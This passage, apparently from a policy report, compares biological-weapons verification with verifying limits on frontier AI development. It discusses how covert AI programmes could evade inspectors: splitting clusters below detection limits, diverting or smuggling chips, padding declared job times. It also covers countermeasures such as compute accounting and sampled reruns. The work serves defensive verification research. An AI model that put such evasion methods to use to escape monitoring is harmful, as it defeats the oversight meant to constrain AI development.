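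A ban on possession also needs more checking than a ban on use, because a hidden stockpile may leave no outward sign for decades, while an attack usually has victims. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) contrasts the Biological Weapons Convention with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of biological and chemical weapons but let governments keep them.

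The negotiators left out inspections anyway. According to Cross (2021), American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept any on-site inspections, and the US negotiator, James Leonard, regarded the treaty as a "gentleman's agreement". The treaty let a member that suspected another of breaking it complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The Soviet programme

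The United States announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union at first opposed Britain's proposal for a treaty, dropped its opposition in 1971 and then negotiated the final wording with the United States. The Soviet Union also became one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records.

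At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to build a large weapons programme around new biotechnology, as Zilinskas (2016) describes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The programme ran for nearly two decades in violation of the treaty. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants. The civilian ones worked under cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and a supposedly commercial drug organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people took part.

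Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who blame a US deception campaign of the late 1960s for falsely suggesting that the country had a secret programme. They call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". Inspections in the United States might have corrected that belief, but a government that wanted the weapons could have found another excuse.

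The programme's worst known accident happened in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city with a military microbiology compound. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the compound and said so publicly the following year. But anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock, and several Western scientists found the meat story plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who later did much to disprove it.

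The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes, which showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin conceded that the military was responsible. Meselson's team then interviewed survivors and the families of the dead, and mapped where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. Bad meat could not explain that pattern. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

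Western governments learned the size of the programme only when people left it. Until then they had badly underestimated it, despite having satellites, intercepted communications and an outbreak to investigate. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty came into force. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992.

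The defectors identified sites for foreign inspectors to visit. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts stalled, restricted access and offered civilian explanations for suspicious equipment, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive. In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a system of visits. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia had promised unlimited access at any time to non-military biological facilities. The three governments would discuss inspecting military sites later, provided that visitors respected confidential information.

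Each side visited several of the other's non-military sites in 1993 and 1994. The Russians also insisted on seeing Western company plants, including some connected with Pfizer, and the drug industry disliked the visits. The governments never agreed on terms for military sites, and the visits gradually stopped. Outsiders still do not know for certain what happened inside the Russian defence ministry's laboratories. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* reports considerable uncertainty about how much of the old capability Russia dismantled.

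Smithson (2025) studies the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes for lessons about detection. Inspections exposed Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave UN inspectors far more access than any arms treaty allows. They discovered that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, although its hospitals used well under a tonne a year. Iraq could not explain the difference and admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. It disclosed much more the following month, after a senior official defected. The excess nutrients helped reveal the weapons programme, but inspectors needed four years to get that far, even in a defeated country.

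### The attempt to add inspectors

Members tried to repair the treaty in the 1990s. In 1994, a conference set up a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote its mandate, which rested on the view that "effective verification could reinforce the Convention". The negotiators could use the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. That treaty also defines what it bans by purpose, but it requires members to declare listed chemicals above set amounts and admit inspectors.

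Talks on a protocol ran from 1995 to 2001. The final draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant facilities, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. Officials would have occasionally visited declared sites, asked about doubtful declarations and investigated suspected violations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes could not save it. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not help verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. He also said it would endanger national security and companies' confidential information, and worried that it would weaken export controls.

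Mahley was probably right that occasional visits would not catch a careful cheat. The protocol's supporters mostly had the more modest aim of forcing governments to make detailed declarations that others could compare with purchases, satellite pictures and defectors' accounts. The import records in Iraq suggest that such comparisons can be valuable. The two sides therefore disagreed partly over whether a check that often fails is worth the burden on honest laboratories.

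American biodefence work soon showed how hard it is to judge purpose. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the US government had secretly built a small germ-production plant from commercial equipment to learn how easily terrorists or a hostile state could do the same. The plant made only harmless microbes, and officials considered the project defensive and legal. American inspectors probably would not have accepted that explanation for a similar plant in Iraq.

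Members did not return seriously to verification until 2022, when they created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, including possible legally binding measures. The group works by consensus, so any member can block its report. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), since revised, would mainly have created another working group to develop compliance and verification measures. The new group would have considered mandatory declarations and on-site checks, and would have reported to a conference due in 2032. The draft would also have expanded the treaty's support unit from four staff to seven.

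Even this has been hard to agree on. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, says Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions. At the August 2026 session, the United States questioned the references to "legally-binding" measures. Delegations also disagreed about export restrictions. Some importing countries resent them, and exporting countries want to control them themselves.

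Negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text by the end of August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but none of it is binding unless they agree on the whole text. They had five working days left, scheduled for 7–11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Members promised to give up the weapons more than fifty years ago. If the group succeeds, they will have a better forum for discussing inspections.

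Biological weapons have still not spread as widely as many people feared, and CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit. No government now admits to having or wanting them. But many armed forces found germs slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their own side, so some governments may have given up little by renouncing them. The convention's record is therefore better evidence that a ban can discourage reluctant governments than that it can stop a government determined to have the weapons.

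### Limits on research and publication

The convention forbids developing weapons but does not mention research, which has left most decisions about risky experiments to scientists and national governments. In 1974 a group of prominent American biologists asked colleagues to pause some genetic-engineering experiments while they worked out safety rules. Researchers largely complied, and a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions the following year. The Soviet weapons programme continued to use genetic engineering in secret. A voluntary pause could make the laboratories that observed it safer, but it did not protect against a government that was hiding its work.

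Publication became the main issue in 2011. That September, Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced an H5N1 bird-flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had obtained a similar result with a hybrid virus. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

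In December, an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The talk in Malta had already revealed that the experiments were feasible, so the board was trying to withhold the methods. Its plan also relied on sharing the details with scientists and health officials who needed them, for example to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The US government had no workable system for sharing them. Reviewers and colleagues already had copies of the papers, and many of the people who would need the details worked abroad.

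A World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March 2012 the American board considered revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to the journal, and granted it. Both papers were in print by the end of June. Flu researchers had meanwhile paused the experiments for 60 days, a pause they later extended to about a year.

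The dispute delayed publication by several months. Nobody is known to have used the papers to make a weapon, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, since few people have both the skill and the motive. The episode is more informative about when to review research, since a reviewer who saw the proposals before the experiments began would have had more choices than a board that received finished manuscripts.

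The US government later moved its controls to that earlier stage. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. This is a form of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The government asked other researchers to pause voluntarily and later let some affected projects continue. In December 2017 it ended the pause and began reviewing the riskiest proposals individually.

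Funding gives a government a practical way to control research, because applicants have to describe their plans and most want to be eligible for another grant. But the pause did not bind private or foreign laboratories that used their own money. Officials also had to predict the results of experiments, which is difficult because scientists run experiments largely to learn results they don't know.

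In May 2025, President Trump went further with an executive order telling agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order covers work that seeks or achieves certain outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, so applying it requires judging both the purpose and the results of research. The White House missed the order's 120-day deadline for replacing the existing policy. The order also called for a strategy for research without federal funding, over which the government has less power.

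### Why knowing was often not enough

Secret weapons makers have often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with controls. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had money, scientifically trained members and its own laboratories. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin. It released material in and around Tokyo several times without causing any known deaths. In one attack it used a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. The group had more success with the nerve gas sarin, which it released in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 people.

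Aum's failures suggest, reassuringly, that biological weapons are difficult to make and use. But it is alarming that the group attempted several attacks in one of the world's largest cities and the authorities did not recognise them at the time. Aum's leaders chose staff for their loyalty and moved on quickly when something failed. A more patient group might have made fewer mistakes and been just as hard to find.

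Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, examined Aum alongside several state programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argued that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge held by teams, and on managers who let those teams share what they learn. The Soviet Union needed several years to start producing an anthrax weapon at a new plant in Kazakhstan, even though the plant had documents and experienced staff from elsewhere. Secrecy also makes programmes less competent, because managers divide the work and keep people from discussing it with each other. If she is right, a ban can do some good even when inspectors find nothing, because it forces violators to work in secret.

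AI might remove some of these obstacles by giving beginners expert advice. The research group Active Site tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks representing a sequence of laboratory work on a virus. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

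These percentages represent about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, and six points would nearly double the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about people who have some training, and the models it tested are more than a year old.

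### What carries over to AI research

A ban on dangerous AI research would share the convention's difficulty in judging purpose. A team that teaches a model to find software flaws may want to repair them or exploit them, and its code and experiments could look the same either way. A regulator could instead forbid research based on its expected results, as the American funding rules do, but would then have to predict which ideas will greatly increase capability.

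Large training runs are easier to check than work with microbes, because chips don't reproduce. A treaty could therefore set a numerical threshold for those runs and judge only smaller research projects by their purpose, although the threshold would still go out of date.

The practical difficulties that defeated Aum are less of an obstacle in AI research. A biologist who follows a published method can fail because of contamination or a badly handled sample, whereas a programmer with the original code, data and settings can rerun most experiments and get nearly the same result. The novice trial is also a poor guide to how much AI would help with software research, because its participants had to carry out the AI's advice by hand. In software research, an AI system can write the code, run it and correct its own mistakes.

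Ouagrham-Gormley's point about organisation probably holds up better. A secret laboratory training a large new model would still struggle to recruit openly or let separate teams discuss their failures. But a group running copied weights would hardly need such teams.

Controls on publishing AI research would probably be weaker than those in biology, judging by the US government's failed attempt to contain encryption software. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting the code without permission could be a crime. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Supporters later printed its source code as a book, because the rules treated books more leniently. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and by 2000 the government had dropped most restrictions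 on exporting retail and open-source encryption.

AI companies can keep their methods and weights private for a time, and many already do. A government could require a review before each release, much as American agencies now review the riskiest virus experiments before paying for them. The H5N1 board had months to argue about papers that few people had read. But if a developer posts model weights publicly, thousands of people may download them before a similar board can meet.

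## How a covert AI programme could avoid notice, and how it could be found

Inspectors can check only the laboratories and chips they know about. A party that wanted to break an AI agreement could build an undeclared data centre or divert chips before anyone registered them. It could also spread the work over many small clusters so that none stood out, or skip large training runs and do research that needs little hardware. But a hidden data centre still uses electricity, diverted chips leave a gap in somebody's records, and scattered clusters need more sites and more people to run them.

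Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers who might try this. Scher, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, has three potential violators in mind:

| Violator | Resources | What outsiders know at the start |
|---|---|---|
| A secret state project | Government money, professional security, perhaps its own hidden data centres | Possibly nothing, including whether it exists |
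| An established AI company | Leading researchers and large clusters | Its name, its staff and its main data centres |
| Academics and small groups | Few chips and little money, but sometimes strong convictions | Little about any one of them, though some may publish or organise events |

A company like OpenAI is easy to find, so the difficulty is checking what its staff do. Small groups would probably progress slowly, so an authority could miss some of them without much harm unless one found an approach that needed far less compute. A secret state project is the hardest case, because the government running it also controls the police and can often control the electricity company.

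Few people could contribute much to any of these projects. Scher's estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. Criminalising the research would also deter most of them. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Government researchers would be overrepresented among those who carried on, because a government can shield its own researchers from prosecution.

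### Three tasks for an enforcer

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks. An authority has to stop monitored facilities from doing forbidden work, stop new chips from going anywhere unmonitored, and find existing chips outside its control. For each task, they look for the enforcement breaking point, the project size below which the available measures fail.

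They expect the monitoring of known facilities to keep working well as projects shrink. Inspectors would watch every chip there, so a violator wouldn't benefit just from needing fewer chips. As a last resort, the authority could cut the power to the building. New chips are also fairly easy to control, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of an essential type of machine. Governments could halt production if they had to. A secret chip factory might become feasible one day, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

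Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to fail. The smaller a facility is, the fainter the signs it gives off and the more innocent buildings there are that look like it. An authority that can't find hidden facilities can monitor only the chips their owners choose to declare.

If governments controlled new chips perfectly, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. The hidden stock could not grow and would shrink as chips wore out, although better methods would let the remaining chips do more. But perfect control is a generous assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically feasible, leaving out commercial resistance, national sovereignty and how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, which far more people own.

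### What a hidden site gives away

Data centres produce a lot of heat, and their cooling equipment is mainly what distinguishes them from other buildings. The table uses figures from Koopmanschap and Barten, who assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling seen from outside | Number of similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size | Roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres this big or bigger, plus some factories |
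| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | More than in the row above, but at most about 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of businesses that use as much power |

In a single test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four of the smaller ones. This is reasonable evidence that outsiders can find large sites by satellite. It doesn't show that small sites are safe from discovery, since an intelligence agency may have better images and can combine them with other information.

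A site that a government actively concealed could be harder to detect than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike most offices and shops, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, which they are unlikely to get if the suspect is the government that regulates it.

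A violator who knows the detection limit could split a large project into sites that each fall below it. Suppose the violator divides 10,000 H100-equivalents among 100 sites, each with a 2% chance of discovery in a year. If the chances are independent, the probability that somebody finds at least one site that year is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A single well-guarded site could be less risky. One discovery might also lead investigators to the other sites through shared suppliers or staff.

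Spreading chips across sites also slows training, because data moves much more slowly between sites than within one building. Researchers are working on training methods that need less communication, which would make scattered clusters more useful. Scher gives decentralised training as an example of research that an agreement might ban because it undermines verification.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

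An authority could also try to trace where all the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten use public data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million untraced, which gives a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

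Knowing who owns a chip is easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covered only 15% of the total, although Epoch was looking only for large sites. An authority with a legal right to companies' sales records should do much better than researchers who rely on satellite pictures and building permits.

Smugglers can get large numbers of AI chips past current controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

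Epoch AI inferred that total from two estimates. One used indictments and press investigations into chips leaving legitimate supply chains. The other used the number of sellers in China's grey market and the amounts they seemed to handle. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Their medians were 530,000 and 700,000, which is close given how wide both intervals were.

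Public allegations of chip smuggling alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two alleged cases account for about nine-tenths of that. Many of the allegations remain unproven, but the amount of undetected smuggling is even more uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of all smuggled chips, partly because that is near the detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is a million at a 10% detection rate and 125,000 at 80%.

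The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but thought the number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

One of the two big cases resembles the stocktaking that nuclear inspectors do. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of smuggling, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia listed about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 needs explaining, but it does not prove that the missing chips went to China.

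Smuggling also differs from breaching a treaty that both governments have signed. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so Chinese sellers can advertise them, and American investigators get no help from the authorities there. A treaty could oblige Beijing to declare those chips, but if Beijing wanted a covert programme, chips that American officials had never located would be an obvious choice for it.

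### What a determined state could divert

In *Plan A*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China jointly track AI chips and move them into data centres that both can inspect. The group estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) by the time the agreement began.

The forecast assumes that China starts the diversion a year before the agreement, and that China carries out the diversion and the United States carries out the plan with equal competence. It also counts the diversion as successful if the United States has no unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if US officials are suspicious. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smugglers had already moved a larger share into China by the end of 2025. The forecast therefore depends on the United States tracking chips much better than it has so far.

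A small share of the world's AI chips can still be a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 0.1% to 1.4% of it would have been 22,000 to 310,000. Even 22,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over four months. In the group's scenario, the agreement comes later, when there are many more chips. Readers who discussed the plan quoted a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the covert project.

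The AI Futures Project still expects such a project to fall far behind. Its best guess is that with a tenth of the research compute, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would go six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8). If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a covert project with 1% of the leading project's compute would go 36 times slower (range about 12 to 64) and take decades to make the progress the leading project made in a year.

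This calculation assumes that the covert project gets no outside help. Methods can leak to it even if chips cannot. According to one participant in the same discussion, the scenario therefore limits progress in algorithms but lets legal projects grow by adding compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It also concedes that no agreement between rivals who distrust each other can work once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers.

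A reader of the AI Futures Project quotes it as putting the chance that a covert project stays hidden and advances fast enough at less than 10%, and as concluding that such a project would not be worth trying. The reader objects that China might gain from signing and cheating even if the project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. That is a fair point, but China would gain the same benefit without cheating, so the covert project has to be worth its own cost and the risk of wrecking the agreement. The group calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess and says its members had different intuitions about it.

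### How little hardware research can need

A violator might not need to train a large model, at least at first. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It uses each innovation's original paper to estimate the hardware and total compute used in the experiments. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

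H100s usually come eight to a server. The world's 20.2 million AI chips would fill about 2.5 million such servers, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which one H100 could perform in a little over a day.

The result is worrying for anyone who hopes to limit research by limiting chips, but it probably understates how much compute a laboratory needs. Barnett could count only published experiments, and researchers usually leave out the ideas that failed. A team that tries 20 ideas and publishes one may have used many times the compute its paper reports. He also counted each innovation once, however much it helped, so half the innovations may not account for half the progress.

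The hardware used for a typical innovation also roughly doubled every year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. But the researchers in Barnett's sample had no particular reason to use less hardware. Researchers working under a limit could run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

Small experiments can also mislead. Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas that work well on a small model fail on a large one. Suppose a covert team has 20 promising ideas, of which two will still help at full size. Without a large test it can't tell which two, and if it builds all 20 into its final model, the other 18 may cancel out the gains. A large test takes more chips, which makes the team easier to find. The team might try to use a declared cluster instead, but inspectors who reviewed the training code there could notice an unfamiliar method.

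Small-scale research is therefore easy to hide but hard to turn into a powerful model without larger runs, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how hard. Scher notes that studies disagree about how far a shortage of compute would hold back automated AI research, and public evidence doesn't settle the question.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detection method produces mostly false alarms when hidden sites are rare. Suppose one building among 10,000 contains a hidden data centre. A test flags 90% of hidden data centres and wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings. It will probably flag the hidden site, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 innocent buildings. The probability that any particular alarm is real is

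0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

An authority that searched every flagged building would disturb about 100 innocent owners to find one violator. A second test can greatly reduce that number if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table shows the effect of adding tests that are each as accurate as the first, when the authority searches a building only if every test flags it.

| Tests that must agree | Innocent buildings flagged | Chance of flagging the hidden site | Probability that an alarm is real |
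|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Two | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Three | 0.01 on average | 73% | 99% |

Requiring a building to fail three tests instead of one reduces false alarms but raises the chance of missing the hidden site from 10% to 27%. An authority could avoid some of that increase by looking more closely at any building that fails two of the three.

The larger problem is that the two tests are not independent. Satellite images and electricity records both detect signs of heavy, continuous power use, so a cold-storage warehouse might look suspicious in both. If half of the innocent buildings flagged by the satellite test are also flagged by the electricity test, about 50 false alarms remain after both, and the probability that an alarm is real is only 1.6%. A purchase record or a statement from a former employee is more useful as a second source, because a warehouse has no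 reason to buy AI chips.

Good information can also narrow the search before testing begins. If a tip cut the candidates from 10,000 buildings to 100, a single alarm from the original test would be right nearly half the time.

All of this assumes that the violator does not adapt. A government that knows how the satellite test works can try to make its site look ordinary, which might cut the test's sensitivity from 90% to 30% without changing the false-alarm rate. The government can't so easily prepare for evidence from a source it doesn't know about, so investigators can also benefit from secrecy.

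### Informants, records and surprise visits

Scher lists eight measures against covert projects and puts whistleblowers first. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Fines can fund that scheme, but a secret state project would pay none, so other governments would have to fund the rewards.

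The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret and how likely each is to reveal it. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year. A project with 1,000 informed staff would have less than a 1% chance (0.999^5,000) of staying secret for five years. With 50 staff, the chance would be 78%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that 1 in 1,000 may be far too high for a closed society. It ran for more than fourteen years under the treaty before a defector revealed its scale. If 20,000 of its staff knew enough to expose it, that is one important defection in 280,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 1,000 people would have less than a 2% chance of exposure in five years. The true rate among those who understood the work was probably higher, because many Soviet staff knew only their own part of it. Leaving the country is also easier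 today than it was for Soviet scientists, but the comparison still suggests that relying on insiders alone would be risky.

If AI systems take over most of the research, there may be hardly any insiders. A laboratory that once needed 1,000 people might need 50 to run the chips and guard the building, and the AI systems doing the research would be easy to copy and hard to detect. Interviews with researchers, and stings that offer them illegal work, would then catch fewer people. Scher points out that closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person, but an authority can monitor only the AI systems running on chips it already knows about.

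Intelligence agencies can search without the suspect's permission. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 expressly allowed each side to watch the other with satellites and similar means, and forbade interference. AI research is harder to see than missile silos because chips and data centres are its only inputs with much physical presence. But agencies can also intercept communications and recruit informants, and they may find projects far smaller than public researchers can detect.

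National intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated weapons programmes. Western agencies badly underestimated the Soviet biological programme. In 2002 American and British agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. An AI authority that depended on national agencies would also have to persuade other governments of findings whose sources it might not be able to reveal.

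Financial records are most useful against companies and private groups, which have to rent chips, pay staff and explain their spending to banks. A payment for chips that don't appear in any declared data centre is a good lead, as Iraq's purchases of bacterial nutrients were. A state can hide the money in a classified budget, but foreign suppliers will still have records of what they sold.

Inspectors eventually have to visit suspected sites. Scher proposes international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has agreed to. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, with no right of refusal. No member has ever used this power. One plausible reason is that it would be embarrassing to accuse another government and find nothing, which is likely unless several sources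 agree, because of false alarms. If members are afraid to demand inspections, the power to do so probably deters little. Regular visits to sites chosen partly at random would be less accusatory, though they would seldom find anything.

Scher is undecided about how easily governments could verify limits on AI research. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems become good at research before governments reach an agreement. Until AI systems reach that point, most covert projects need both experts and chips, so investigators can look for either.

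## Why inspecting declared sites leaves doubt

At a declared data centre, inspectors know where the chips are and who owns them. They still have to establish that the declared work ran, that nothing else ran, and that the agreement permitted the work. Suppose a company reports that 10,000 chips spent March running a chatbot. The report could be false because the chips were training a new model. It could be incomplete because the chatbot needed only 8,000 chips and the rest did other work. Or it could be true, but the chatbot's users included a team using it to invent better training methods.

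### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, the basic check on a declared site. The operator keeps a record of what the chips were used for. Inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, then work out whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

This is like accounting for material at a plutonium plant and has the same weakness at large sites. In a year, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors confirm all but 2% of that, the unconfirmed remainder is about 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of what a developer would need to reach a limit of 10^25. At a site with a million H100s, the same 2% is 25 times the limit.

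An operator can also gain spare capacity by exaggerating how long permitted work takes. If a job needs 80 hours and the operator declares 100, the chips have 20 hours for something else, even though the declared job really ran. Inspectors therefore have to estimate how quickly an efficient operator could have finished. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list this among the open research problems. They compare several sources of technical evidence:

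| Source | What it shows | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Traces of the programs that ran | Governments may not trust the chip's supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the site's total activity | Inspectors also need a trusted computer to check that the declarations are accurate |

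Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check this layout without seeing any code. It would do little to stop research, though, since many experiments need far fewer than 128 chips.

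### Rerunning a sample

Inspectors can check that a training run happened as declared by repeating parts of it. The operator saves the model at regular intervals during the run. Inspectors load one saved version, perform the declared calculation and compare the result with the next saved version.

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would choose segments at random. If a share f of the segments is false, each choice has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest one. The probability that n choices all do is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

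1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of segments are false and inspectors rerun 300 chosen at random, the chance that they rerun at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical training run of 10^26 FLOP, split into 100,000 equal segments, where inspectors rerun the sampled segments on 1,000 H100s.

| Share of segments that is false | Reruns for a 95% chance of catching one | Compute in the false segments | Time the reruns take |
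|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10^25 FLOP | Less than a day |
| 1% | 299 | 10^24 FLOP | 9 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10^23 FLOP | About 3 months |

The number of reruns needed to detect falsification depends on the share of the declared run that is false and hardly at all on the run's length. Sampling therefore takes little compute relative to a huge run, but even a false 1% of such a run is a lot of compute.

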